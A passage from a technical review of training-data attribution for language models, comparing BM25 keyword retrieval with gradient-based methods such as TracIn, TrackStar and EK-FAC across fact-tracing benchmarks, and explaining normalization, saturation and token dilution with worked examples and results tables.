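A sentence of average length that mentions "Carleton College" and "USA" scores 19.7. One that is unrelated to the college but contains "located", "following", "country" and "USA" scores 17.4. If the first sentence says "United States" instead of "USA", it loses 5.3 points and falls below the unrelated one. The words "the following country" are meant to make the language model answer with a country but are no use in a search.

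The results with reworded prompts fit this. In one of their two new prompt sets, Chang and colleagues dropped the words that served only to constrain the model's answer, so "was born in the city of:" became "was born in". BM25's MRR rose from 0.592 to 0.617, while TrackStar's fell. BM25's scores in these papers are therefore not the best it could achieve, since nobody tuned the queries for it.

The way benchmark builders make their labels also helps BM25. Chang and colleagues had annotations for whole abstracts and needed to work out which sentence in each one states the fact. They accepted a sentence if it contained the annotated mentions of the subject, object and relation. They also accepted it if the abstract as a whole states the fact and the sentence contains some form of both the subject's and the object's names. They didn't count mentions that were only a pronoun, such as "she". As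 a result, almost every sentence labelled correct contains both names, and "She was born in Warsaw" isn't labelled correct for any query about Curie. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this tilts the labels slightly towards word matching, but without the second rule they would have missed many sentences that state the fact.

Some labels in FTRACE-TREX are loose in a similar way. For the query "Kenneth Leighton plays piano", the sentence that BM25 ranked first says that the composer Kenneth Leighton wrote a fantasia for piano. The benchmark counts this as correct, although the sentence doesn't say that he played the piano. BM25's second and third results were the same sentence with different words blanked out. For a label like this one, a method that just looks for "Kenneth", "Leighton" and "piano" agrees with the benchmark more closely than a careful reader would.

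Careless labels don't explain the whole result, however. On C4, a model labeled each passage by judging whether it supports the fact, without any rule about names, and BM25's MRR was higher there than on the T-REx sentences. People who write down a fact about someone tend to use that person's name, on the web as much as in Wikipedia.

Others give the same explanation. Jiao and colleagues attribute BM25's lead in their rerun to supporting examples that share much of their wording and structure with the queries. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that BM25 beats influence functions on some fact-tracing benchmarks and trails them on others. They attribute its strong results on their own made-up facts to distinctive words that each query shares with its documents.

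### Model-based methods also match words

If shared names identify the right document, any method that does well on these benchmarks probably uses them. The 2022 study provides direct evidence of this for its two model-based methods, TracIn and the embeddings. Akyürek and colleagues computed scores from different layers of mT5 and from combinations of layers. Both methods got their best results from the embedding layer, the table at the bottom of the network that holds one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word).

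The embedding method works best when it represents a text by the average of its token vectors, taken before the network has combined them. This average ignores word order and context, so the method treats the text as a bag of words, as BM25 does. Unlike BM25, it partly counts words with similar meanings as matches, because their vectors may be close to each other, but it also gives a common word as much weight as a rare name. Akyürek and colleagues conclude that much of the method's success comes from lexical similarity.

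The case of TracIn is more interesting, since it uses gradients. The gradient for the embedding layer has a separate part for each token in the vocabulary. If a token doesn't occur in a text, changing its vector has no effect on the loss for that text, so its part of the gradient is zero. When one multiplies the gradients of a query $q$ and a document $z$, only the tokens that occur in both can contribute:

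$$\nabla_E L(q)\cdot\nabla_E L(z)=\sum_{t\,\in\, q\,\cap\, z}\nabla_{E_t}L(q)\cdot\nabla_{E_t}L(z)$$

Here $E$ is the whole embedding table and $E_t$ is the vector for token $t$. Like BM25, the score is a sum over the words that the query and the document share, so it would be zero if they had no tokens in common. In practice they always share a few, such as the marker for the blank. Scaling the gradients to length one only divides the sum by a number, so the score is still a sum over shared words.

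BM25 weights each shared word by its rarity and its count. TracIn on the embedding layer multiplies two gradients that have passed back through the entire network, so a word's weight also depends on its context and on the prediction target. Akyürek and colleagues stress this point, which is why this form of TracIn isn't simply a worse version of BM25. But it uses context only to decide how much a shared word should count, so, like BM25, it can't find a paraphrase that has no shared words.

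For the query "Mishal Husain works for BBC", TracIn, the embeddings and BM25 all ranked the same correct sentence first, which says that Husain joined a BBC spelling show as its word pronouncer. TracIn's next two results were about Tasneem Zehra Husain, a Pakistani physicist, and Abdul Aziz Bin Dato Haji Husain, who was born in Kuching. For "Kenneth Leighton plays piano", its top three results were about somebody educated at Leighton Park School, a priest called Kenneth Augustine Bray and a church on Leighton Road. TracIn evidently responded to the names, but these five results each matched only one part of the name, whereas BM25 found sentences with both.

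BM25 also made mistakes. Its third result for the Husain query begins "He now works for the BBC", which matches everything except the person's name. Two examples can't show how common either kind of mistake is, but they suggest why the MRRs differ. BM25 gives a sentence that contains a full name and the answer points for each of those words, with the most points for the rarest. TracIn has no such rule to rank a full match above a partial one.

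This evidence doesn't carry over directly to TrackStar, because Chang and colleagues left the embedding layer out of their gradients. In the higher layers, two texts can have similar gradients without sharing any words, so TrackStar isn't limited to word matching as TracIn on the embedding layer is. Some of its results still look like matches to a similar but wrong name. For the query "Lars Johansson speaks the following language: Swedish", the passage it ranked first is about a Lars Johan Larsson, born in 1849, who married a Sofia Johansdotter. The passage doesn't mention a language, but it could still have made "Swedish" a more likely answer for somebody called Lars Johansson. TrackStar is meant to estimate this kind of effect, which the labels don't capture.

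## Why gradient-based scores miss documents that state the fact

The labels explain part of BM25's lead, since a passage can influence an answer without stating it. But they don't explain top results that seem unrelated to the query. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of: Detroit", TrackStar's top passage out of 365 million advertises a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. Chang and colleagues found relatively few results this irrelevant, but many of them were long or repetitive passages, which suggests that the problem is how the score adds up and compares gradients. Several such problems have known causes and at least partial remedies.

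### Gradient size

The dot product of two gradients depends on their sizes as well as their directions. A passage's gradient is the sum of the gradients of all its tokens, and C4 passages can have up to 2,048 tokens, so long passages tend to have large gradients. A large gradient that points only slightly in the query's direction can score higher than a small one that matches the query closely.

The usual remedy is unit normalization, the scaling to length one that Akyürek and colleagues applied to TracIn and that Sindlinger and colleagues also use. Chang and colleagues measured how much it helps by switching TrackStar's corrections on and off, using the 19.6 million T-REx sentences:

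| Corrections | MRR | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain dot product) | 0.064 | 0.114 |
| Unit normalization | 0.266 | 0.358 |
| Unit normalization and general curvature | 0.290 | 0.399 |
| Unit normalization and scaling of each gradient entry | 0.300 | 0.413 |
| All of these | 0.295 | 0.406 |
| TrackStar (all of these, with curvature adapted to the queries) | 0.365 | 0.496 |
| BM25, for comparison | 0.592 | 0.773 |

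Unit normalization alone raised MRR from 0.064 to 0.266, more than all the other corrections added together. On C4, it raised MRR from 0.003 to 0.252. C4 passages vary far more in length than single sentences, and without normalization the top results were often long and irrelevant.

A small candidate pool can hide this problem because it may contain no sentences with unusually large gradients, while a pool of millions contains many. When Chang and colleagues ran TRAK with only 300 wrong candidates per query, as earlier work had done, its MRR was 0.401. With all 19.6 million sentences, it was 0.001. They blame the drop partly on the lack of unit normalization and partly on TRAK's choice of loss.

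Unit normalization can also overcorrect for document length. Suppose that one token's gradient matches the query gradient exactly, and the other tokens have gradients of the same size in unrelated directions. As the document gets longer, the matching part stays the same, but the size of the whole gradient grows with the square root of the number of tokens. The cosine for a document of $n$ tokens is therefore $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.29 for a 12-token sentence and 0.065 for a 240-token page, although both contain the same evidence. BM25 also corrects for length, but its parameter $b$ allows a partial correction, whereas a cosine always applies the full one.

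### Wording that all the queries share

The T-REx queries come from 97 templates, such as "is located in the following country". The template's words contribute to the query's gradient just as the subject's name does. A sentence with similar wording can then score high for every query of that type, whatever the sentence is about. Even with general curvature corrections, Chang and colleagues found many top results that mainly imitated the template.

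TrackStar deals with this by using the queries themselves to estimate which directions are uninformative. It mixes two matrices:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{eval}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{train}}$$

$R_{\text{train}}$ measures how large the candidate documents' gradients tend to be along each direction, and $R_{\text{eval}}$ does the same for the queries. TrackStar multiplies both the document's and the query's gradient by $R^{-1/2}$ before unit normalization. This shrinks their components along any direction in which $R$ is large, including directions the queries share.

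In a two-dimensional example, the first direction represents the template and the second represents Carleton College. The query's gradient is (3, 1). Document A has the same wording as the query but is about a museum, and its gradient is (3, 0). Document B is about the college, and its gradient is (0.5, 1). The cosines with the query are 0.95 for A and 0.71 for B, so A ranks first. Suppose $R_{\text{train}}$ is 1 along both directions, while $R_{\text{eval}}$ is 9 along the template direction and 1 along the other. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the mixture is 8.2 along the template direction and 1 along the other. Dividing each gradient component by the square root of the mixture's value in that direction changes the cosines to 0.72 for A and 0.80 for B, so B ranks first.

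Chang and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that about 1,000 of the 65,536 gradient components would shrink. The resulting $\lambda$ was 0.90 for T-REx and 0.99 for C4, whose longer passages make $R_{\text{train}}$ larger. Using $R_{\text{eval}}$ alone would magnify directions that are rare among the queries, and with few queries $R_{\text{eval}}$ might not be invertible.

The adapted correction raised the MRR from 0.295 to 0.365. But it requires a set of similar queries, and someone has to decide which shared features don't matter. It also gives TrackStar information that BM25 didn't have in this comparison. The equivalent for BM25 would be to delete the template's words from the query, and BM25 was already well ahead without that.

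### Saturation

A sentence has a small gradient if the model already predicts it well. This is a problem for fact tracing, because a model that has learned a fact will often predict the words that state it.

The effect is easy to quantify for a single token. If the model gives the token probability $p$, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) is $-\log p$. Compare this with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Their gradients are

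$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p}, \qquad \nabla L_{\text{log-odds}} = -\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

and therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

The cross-entropy and log-odds gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. The cross-entropy gradient is half the size of the log-odds gradient at $p = 0.5$ and one hundredth of the size at $p = 0.99$. Yu and colleagues show that the log-odds gradient doesn't vanish this way. Its size with respect to the model's raw output scores is always between 1 and $\sqrt{2}$, however confident the model is.

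Each token's contribution to a document's gradient is scaled by its own factor $(1-p)$, which shrinks the contribution of tokens the model already predicts confidently. Suppose the model predicts "Warsaw" with probability 0.99 and "1867" with probability 0.5 in the sentence "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867". If the log-odds gradients of the two tokens are equally large, the year contributes 50 times as much as the birthplace to the sentence's gradient, so the sentence may rank low for a query about the birthplace. Unit normalization doesn't help because it scales both contributions by the same amount. The query's own factor doesn't affect the ranking when the answer is one token, because it multiplies every document's score equally.

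Evidence of saturation from pretrained models is weak. Chang and colleagues propose saturation as a reason why TrackStar's MRR was slightly lower on facts the model got right than on facts it got wrong. But Gecko, which doesn't use the model's gradients, showed a larger drop (0.030, against 0.021 for TrackStar). The facts the model got wrong may have been easier to find in text.

TrackStar's top results contain fewer supporting passages for facts whose subject and answer appear together in at least 10,000 C4 passages. For "Munich Symphony Orchestra originated in the following country: Germany", the first result describes a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The model presumably learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, so the relevant gradients could have been tiny by the end. This group also contains some broken queries, such as "City is located in the following country: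 United States", which may account for part of the drop.

One remedy is to compute gradients at a checkpoint from before the model learned the fact. This may be why TracIn did better on FTRACE-TREX with the earlier checkpoints. Another is to remove the factor $(1-p)$ by using log-odds gradients. Yu and colleagues tested this on a benchmark where they controlled what the model learned and from which documents.

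### A benchmark of invented facts

Earlier fact-tracing benchmarks differ in their documents, queries and models at once, so it is hard to tell why a method does well on one and badly on another. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) of Yu and colleagues changes one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open-weight language model, on invented facts, which it could only have learned from the new documents. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the full weights.

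In Function Bindings, one of CATT's two tasks, each fact is an imaginary function that returns the same value for every input. The function's name and value are both new tokens added to the model's vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote documents of 109 to 170 words about each function, in styles such as tutorials, test files and cheat sheets. A query reads "The output of f(67) is", with the function's new token in place of "f". All query inputs are between 1 and 100. The documents never use inputs in that range or the phrase "the output of", so the model can't have memorized the query and has to apply what it learned.

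In Rule Routings, each fact is a rule for sending one category of objects to a queue called Cedar or Birch. For example, luggage might go to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar otherwise, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. The documents might describe a suitcase, while the query asks about a valise with a combination of properties that appears in none of the documents.

Yu and colleagues varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50 and the number of facts from 25 to 100. In some versions of Function Bindings, they also added one distractor for every document about a fact. A distractor is a single line that copies the form of a query and ends in the correct answer but names a different function. It has about 12 tokens, while the real documents have around 250.

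For each version, they trained three models that differed only in the order of the training data. The models learned Function Bindings perfectly when each fact had five or more documents, and somewhat less reliably with distractors. On Rule Routings, accuracy rose from 69 percent with three documents per rule to 96 percent with fifty.

To keep training at about 1,000 steps, Yu and colleagues went through the data 200 times when there was one document per fact but only four times when there were fifty. Comparing results across numbers of documents therefore mixes any effect of having more documents with the effect of training less on each one.

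### What made the existing methods fail

CATT measures recall at *N*, where *N* is the number of documents that state each fact. A method scores 1 if those *N* documents fill the first *N* places. With 50 facts, a random ranking scores 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

On Function Bindings without distractors, TRAK's recall fell from 0.88 with one document per fact to 0.07 with fifty, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Apart from variants of TRAK, no other gradient-based method averaged more than 0.3. In principle, more documents needn't lower recall, because each of the fifty may contribute less to teaching the fact but should still contribute more than an unrelated document.

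Much of TRAK's collapse came from compressing the gradients. The version above reduced each gradient from 130 million numbers to 4,000. With about 127,000 numbers per gradient, TRAK started at 0.97 and fell only to 0.51.

Distractors lowered scores more. TRAK's recall was almost zero for every number of documents, and EK-FAC's average dropped from 0.59 to 0.06. On Rule Routings, no gradient-based method scored above 0.32, even without distractors.

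BM25 had a recall of 1.00 on Rule Routings and on Function Bindings without distractors. With distractors, its recall on Function Bindings averaged 0.96, falling from 1.00 with one document per fact to 0.89 with fifty. Distractors contain every word of the query except the function's name and the particular input, and BM25's length correction favors them because they are short. The documents that state the fact usually still score higher because they contain the function's name. In Rule Routings, each rule has its own set of property words, which identify the right documents as well as a name would.

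Yu and colleagues conclude that the number of facts has a weaker effect than the other two properties. This was true for most methods, but not for EK-FAC. With ten documents per fact, its recall on Function Bindings fell from 0.67 for 50 facts to 0.22 for 100.

### Dilution over tokens

A document's gradient is a sum or average over its tokens, so its score can be split into a score for each token. Yu and colleagues did this and found that only a few tokens in a document contained the evidence, and that the scores of the other tokens masked theirs. They call this dilution.

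Suppose, for example, that a document has 240 tokens, four of which state the fact and score 5 each. The other tokens have random scores around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The four useful tokens add 20 to the document's total, but the sum of the random scores has a standard deviation of about 15. Roughly one in ten documents that don't state the fact would reach a total of 20 by chance, so in a pool of 2,500 documents, about 250 would outrank a typical correct one. Averaging only the four highest token scores instead would give the correct document 5 and a document without the fact about 2.4.

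Repetition makes the problem worse. For the query "Présent is in the following language: English", used to trace a wrong answer by the model, one of TrackStar's top results is a web page that repeatedly says an entry is only available in English. Chang and colleagues suspect that many weakly relevant statements can add up to a high score. Unit normalization removes the increase in the gradient's size, but the gradient of a page that only repeats one statement still points in that statement's direction. An ordinary page that states the fact once also contains other text, which pulls its gradient away from the query's, so its cosine similarity can be lower.

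Yu and colleagues combined two changes. They replaced cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients, and they scored each document by the average of its ten highest token scores. Across six methods, this raised recall by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (a plain dot product of gradients), averaged over all the versions of the benchmark. They also tested each change separately. The next table gives average recall with 50 facts:

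| Task and method | Cross-entropy, all tokens averaged | Cross-entropy, top ten | Log-odds, all tokens averaged | Log-odds, all tokens summed | Log-odds, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function Bindings, dot product | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Function Bindings, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, dot product | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
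| Rule Routings, dot product | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Rule Routings, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

Dilution only partly explains these misses. On Function Bindings without distractors, changing the loss raised the dot product's recall from 0.07 to 0.99, even though the score still used every token. Selecting the top ten tokens without changing the loss raised recall only to 0.12. This points to saturation as the main cause. The models had trained on these documents up to 200 times, so they probably assigned very high probability to the tokens that state the fact.

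When distractors are present, much of the failure comes from document length. Averaging over all tokens divides a real document's score by about 250 and a distractor's by 12, which strongly favors the distractors. Summing the token scores instead raises recall from 0.05 to 0.85 for the dot product and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. The clearest evidence for dilution itself comes from EK-FAC with ordinary cross-entropy gradients on the version without distractors, where selecting the top ten tokens raises recall from 0.59 to 0.89.

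### How much of BM25's lead survives the repairs

The repaired methods compare with BM25 as follows, again in average recall with 50 facts:

| Method | Function Bindings | With distractors | Rule Routings |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, repaired | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Dot product, repaired | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| TracIn (compressed gradients), repaired | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| TrackStar, repaired | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
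| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

On Function Bindings, BM25's lead disappears after the repairs. The models and documents stayed the same, so the gradients must already have contained enough information to find the right documents, but the original scores didn't capture it. At least part of BM25's lead on this kind of benchmark therefore comes from fixable faults in the estimators.

With distractors, three of the repaired methods do slightly better than BM25, but this may be easier than it looks. A real document usually repeats the answer several times, while a distractor contains it once, so averaging the top ten token scores favors real documents even if the method doesn't use the function's name. TrackStar still does far worse. Yu and colleagues suspect that its normalization gives short documents too much weight, but they haven't confirmed this.

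BM25 still performs far better on Rule Routings. The log-odds scores concentrate on tokens that match the query's answer, which works on Function Bindings because each value belongs to one function. In Rule Routings, the answer is always Cedar or Birch, and documents about every category contain both words. A score that depends mostly on the answer would poorly distinguish documents about luggage from documents about fruit, whereas BM25 can use the names of the properties.

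The repairs also help much less with real text. For a retraining experiment on FTRACE-TREX, Yu and colleagues had each method select 11,522 training examples for 50 facts, the same number as are labeled correct. On average, the original EK-FAC selection contained 17 percent of a fact's correct examples, the repaired version's contained 28 percent, and BM25's contained 76 percent.

An older result suggests that log-odds gradients could make attribution worse in a large corpus. TRAK uses these gradients and corrects for the difference from cross-entropy with a single factor for the whole document, one minus the average token probability. In the T-REx test of Chang and colleagues, this factor had little effect, so TRAK's document gradients were close to pure log-odds gradients, and its MRR was 0.001. When they applied the factor to each token separately, which turns the gradients back into cross-entropy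 gradients, the MRR rose to 0.122. Log-odds gradients may do worse because they give full weight to every easily predicted token, including the many unrelated to the fact. Selecting the top tokens, which TRAK doesn't do, might solve this.

Whether removing $(1-p)$ fixes the score also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Training uses cross-entropy, so the factor belongs in any estimate of what one more step on a document would do. If the model already predicts "Warsaw" with probability 0.99, another step on that word will change little. But the same word may have had a large effect earlier, when the model was still learning the fact, and a gradient from the end of training understates that effect. Higher recall on CATT could mean that log-odds gradients recover this earlier effect, or only that they are better at finding documents that contain the answer.

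## What happens when shared words no longer identify the answer

In the fact-tracing benchmarks above, a query and its supporting documents nearly always share a rare name. Yu and colleagues added distractors to CATT but left the function's name in place, so BM25 still found most of the right documents. Other experiments change the names, the answers or the wording of the question.

If a gradient-based method overtakes BM25 once shared words no longer identify the answer, it must be using something other than exact words. But a dense text embedding such as Gecko can also match paraphrases, so a win over BM25 can't show that gradients were needed unless the comparison includes such an embedding.

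### Invented entities with four names each

Akyürek and colleagues suspected that two features of FTRACE-TREX put TracIn at a disadvantage. mT5 had already learned many of the facts, and the queries shared names with the sentences that state them. In 2022 they built a second benchmark, FTRACE-SYNTH, to address both.

The synthetic dataset has 5,000 invented entities, each identified by a number and written in four ways. Entity 4 can appear as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". Random facts link the entities through 37 relations taken from TREx, such as "was born in", and each relation has a paraphrase ("birth place is"). Because the facts are random, the model can't infer one from another. Each training example states two facts, and about 62 examples state the fact in a given query. mT5 answered none of the queries correctly before fine-tuning and 81 percent afterwards.

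BM25 split the text at spaces, so it treated "entity-3300" and "MMMCCC-entity" as unrelated words. If the four forms are equally common, only about four of the 62 examples that state a fact, or one in sixteen, write both entities as the query does. Those are enough to put a correct example first but not to fill the top ten. The next results are examples that match only one name, and many of those state a different fact about the same entity.

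The results fit this. They are averages over two samples of 200 queries, multiplied by 100, using the fine-tuned model:

| Method | MRR | Precision at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 87.69 | 52.02 |
| TracIn | 100.00 | 99.50 |
| Embeddings from the model | 99.58 | 97.12 |
| TracIn and embeddings combined | 100.00 | 98.07 |
| Same answer as the query (no model) | 36.47 | 30.43 |

TracIn overtook BM25 mainly because its MRR rose so much, from 48.56 on FTRACE-TREX to 100 here. BM25's MRR also rose, from 77.55, so the loss of word matches doesn't by itself explain the reversal. TracIn may have improved because saturation ended, since every fact was new to the model. The benchmark may also be easier in general. Its examples contain only two short template sentences, and even the baseline that only matches the answer rose from 14.50 to 36.47.

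The embedding method also improved, from 64.29 to 99.58. It doesn't use gradients, so vanishing gradients can't have held it back on FTRACE-TREX. This suggests something other than saturation accounts for part of TracIn's improvement too, but the experiment changed too many things at once to tell how much.

TracIn's perfect score is also an upper bound because, as on FTRACE-TREX, the model-based methods ranked a small pool that contained every correct example. BM25's score holds for the full set of 3.19 million examples, so TracIn's win here is less certain.

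Akyürek and colleagues didn't include a text embedding from outside the model. The fine-tuned model's own embeddings came within three points of TracIn's precision, so gradients added little beyond the model's representations. Even access to the model may be unnecessary, since a simple rule that rewrites Roman numerals as Arabic ones and puts the parts of each name in the same order would restore BM25's name matches.

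### Facts with swapped answers

DATE-LM, the benchmark suite of Jiao and colleagues, evaluates attribution methods in three stages. A method scores every training example, a fixed rule selects examples by score, and the suite either compares the selection with labels or trains a model on it. Any method that scores each example can take part, whether or not it uses the model. The suite provides trained models and a public leaderboard, and it covers data selection, toxicity filtering, and fact tracing.

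For the factual task, Jiao and colleagues wanted to disrupt the word overlap that helped BM25 on FTRACE. They picked 20 entities that serve as answers to factual prompts, such as Microsoft, Canada and piano. In half of the training examples for each entity, they replaced the correct answer with a particular wrong one. The procedure they describe leaves the prompts unchanged, although their introduction calls it paraphrasing. With 3,000 unrelated facts added, the training set had 5,473 examples.

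In one training example, the prompt "Caciocavallo was created in the country of" is followed by "Canada" instead of "Italy". After fine-tuning, the model wrongly completes "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". The task is to trace this answer to the training examples where Canada replaced Italy.

The Caciocavallo example doesn't mention Pietro Ferrero, so it can't support any claim about where he died. It may instead have taught the model a habit of saying Canada where Italy is correct. The labels therefore mark the examples that presumably taught this habit, rather than factual support as they did on FTRACE.

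There is some evidence that these examples, as a group, led the models to give the swapped answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave it on 43.6 percent of the held-out prompts after training on this data, compared with 1.9 percent without it. The rise was smaller for the other models, from 2.3 to 9.1 percent for Pythia-1B and from 0.8 to 13.6 percent for Llama 3.2 1B.

The full results are below. DataInf is a cheaper approximation of influence functions, and neither it nor EK-FAC could scale to the largest model.

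| Method | Recall at 50, Pythia-1B | Recall at 50, Llama 3.2 1B | Recall at 50, Llama 3.1 8B | MRR, Pythia-1B | MRR, Llama 3.2 1B | MRR, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 | 0.771 | 0.683 | 0.826 |
| Representation similarity | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 | 0.790 | 0.758 | 0.965 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 | 0.768 | 0.786 | 0.303 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.970 |
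| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 | 0.772 | 0.807 | 0.991 |
| DataInf | 0.472 | 0.475 | – | 0.765 | 0.785 | – |
| EK-FAC | 0.465 | 0.485 | – | 0.766 | 0.881 | – |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that attribution methods consistently outperform the baselines. This is true for recall against BM25, except for the plain dot product on the largest model. But on Pythia-1B, BM25 has a slightly higher MRR than three of the five gradient-based methods, and representation similarity has a higher MRR than four of them. On Llama 3.1 8B, representation similarity practically ties with the gradient cosine on both recall and MRR.

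Small differences in this table mean little because there are so few queries. Jiao and colleagues held out about 275 prompts, based on the proportions they give. They kept only those where the model gave the swapped answer in all five runs, which leaves at most about 25 queries for Pythia-1B, 37 for Llama 3.2 1B and 120 for Llama 3.1 8B.

BM25's MRR of 0.68 to 0.83 also suggests that a good deal of word overlap remains. The query and its correct examples no longer share a subject, but they can share the answer, "Canada", and sometimes the wording of the relation. BM25's recall is probably low because it also gives weight to words like "life" and "ended", so it retrieves examples about other people's deaths that have different answers. Gradient-based methods compute the query's loss on the answer, so they may focus more on "Canada".

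The same-answer baseline that Akyürek and colleagues used could test this. It did badly on FTRACE-TREX, but it might do well here, since the correct examples are a large share of those with the answer "Canada". If it matched the gradient cosine, that method's advantage over BM25 would show only that taking the answer into account helps.

This task included no text embedding from outside the model under study. The closest substitute is representation similarity, which uses the model's own vectors. Its results show that much of the improvement over BM25 doesn't require gradients, but not whether that improvement requires the model.

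### Ranking by the difference between two sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues kept the training text's wording and changed the ranking rule. They also checked that each query depended on particular training data by training one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that carry a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. They then analysed only the queries that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong.

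Each query is a pair of sentences that differ only in the property, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The main ranking uses a contrast, where $s^+$ is the correct sentence and $s^-$ the incorrect one:

$$\Delta\mathcal{I}(z)=\mathcal{I}(z,s^+)-\mathcal{I}(z,s^-)$$

The subtraction is meant to cancel everything the sentences share, so that a training sentence ranks high only if it favours the correct version. K-FAC (EK-FAC without the final refit of the curvature), TrackStar, a gradient cosine and the BM25 baseline ranked five million sampled sentences, plus the sentences for the fact in question.

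The grammar results are for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. The best gradient-based method had a precision at 10 of 86 percent on sentences like "There are few cars", about 51 percent on word order in questions and on words like "anymore" that need a negation, and 30 percent on reflexives like "himself". BM25 scored 100 percent on reflexives, tied with the best gradient-based method on questions, and did worse on the other two constructions.

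BM25's scores follow from the way it adds up words. If $w(t,z)$ is the amount that a word $t$ contributes to the score of document $z$, all the shared words cancel in the contrast:

$$\text{BM25}(z,s^+)-\text{BM25}(z,s^-)=w(\text{himself},z)-w(\text{herself},z)$$

This is simply a search for "himself". The property is the use of a reflexive pronoun, so any sentence containing the word is likely to count as correct.

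For facts, the same cancellation ruins the search. With "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the contrast becomes

$$w(\text{France},z)-w(\text{Germany},z)$$

When the query no longer contains "Paris", BM25 scores a sentence about a French football match as high as one about Paris and France if both have the same length and mention France equally often. Only sentences with both names count as correct, and BM25 can no longer match the rare name that made it so effective in ordinary fact tracing.

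The model predicts "France" after reading "Paris is in", so the gradient for that word depends on the whole prompt. A gradient-based score can therefore still contain information about Paris after the subtraction. This means the comparison lets gradient-based methods use the subject in their search but removes it from BM25's.

BM25 improved substantially on facts when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked by the correct sentence alone, which supports this explanation. The gradient-based rankings for facts were fairly similar under both rules. BM25's poor result on facts therefore comes largely from the contrast with an incorrect sentence, and someone tracing a real model output would usually have no such sentence to subtract.

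Even with this advantage, the gradient-based methods found few sentences that mention both the subject and the answer. Their precision at 10 was at most 35 percent for a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text and 26 percent for one trained on Wikipedia. Of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66 percent contained only one of the two names and 19 percent contained both. Twenty-two percent were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame unit normalization, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

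The model may have learned the fact from these sentences with one name, even though the evaluation counts only sentences with both names as hits. To remove a fact from the training data, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted every sentence they found with both names. If one of the names had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that contained that name without the other. The filtered model lost the fact after both kinds of sentences were deleted, so the original model could have learned it from either kind.

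The deleted sentences also don't explain everything the model knew. The Wikipedia model had learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that had reasonable evidence in its corpus. By the study's criterion, only 261 of these depended on the deleted sentences, so the model still knew about 400 without them. The search for names may have missed some sentences, and the model may have guessed some answers from other patterns. The Wikipedia results above cover the 261 facts, and the results for the other corpus cover only 52.

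The grammar results test more directly whether K-FAC goes beyond matching words. Sindlinger and colleagues took the retrieved sentences that contained the right construction and checked whether they used the same expression as the query. For words like "anymore", about 30 percent used a different expression from the same group, such as "ever" for "at all". The share was 11.3 percent for "there are" sentences and averaged below 3 percent for reflexives and questions. K-FAC evidently can connect different words with the same grammatical role, but for reflexives it mostly found the same pronoun.

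It also found related constructions that the labels exclude. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself", because both require a pronoun that agrees with "boy". BM25 could also find that sentence under ordinary ranking, because both sentences contain "boy" and "hurt".

BM25 was the only retrieval baseline in this study. A dense text embedding would have been a particularly useful addition because it turns the whole sentence into one vector. The difference between the vectors for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany" could still reflect Paris, so using the contrast might hurt the embedding's performance less than it hurts BM25's.

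### Fabricated articles and disguised questions

*DataDignity* did include dense text embeddings among the methods it compared, on a benchmark designed to make tracing difficult for text retrieval. The benchmark, FakeWiki, has 3,537 fabricated encyclopedia articles, each with five short-answer questions. The paper further trained nine open-weight chat models, with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and rewritten versions of them, but not on the questions. It then tested how well each method found the article behind each answer.

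Three kinds of rewriting separate a text's wording from its facts. Paraphrases keep the facts and change the wording. "Retro-generated" articles embed the facts in a text about an unrelated topic. "Anti-documents" keep the topic, the name and most of the wording but remove or alter the facts that answer the questions. Paraphrases and retro-generated articles count as correct results, while anti-documents count as wrong. A query counts as a success if any correct version appears in the top ten results.

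The researchers asked each question in its original form and in four disguised forms. Obfuscation replaces many of the question's content words with unrelated ones and supplies a key for decoding them. Role-play puts the question into a scenario, and noise injection surrounds it with irrelevant text. Indirect prompting asks for the answer in a roundabout way, sometimes through several steps.

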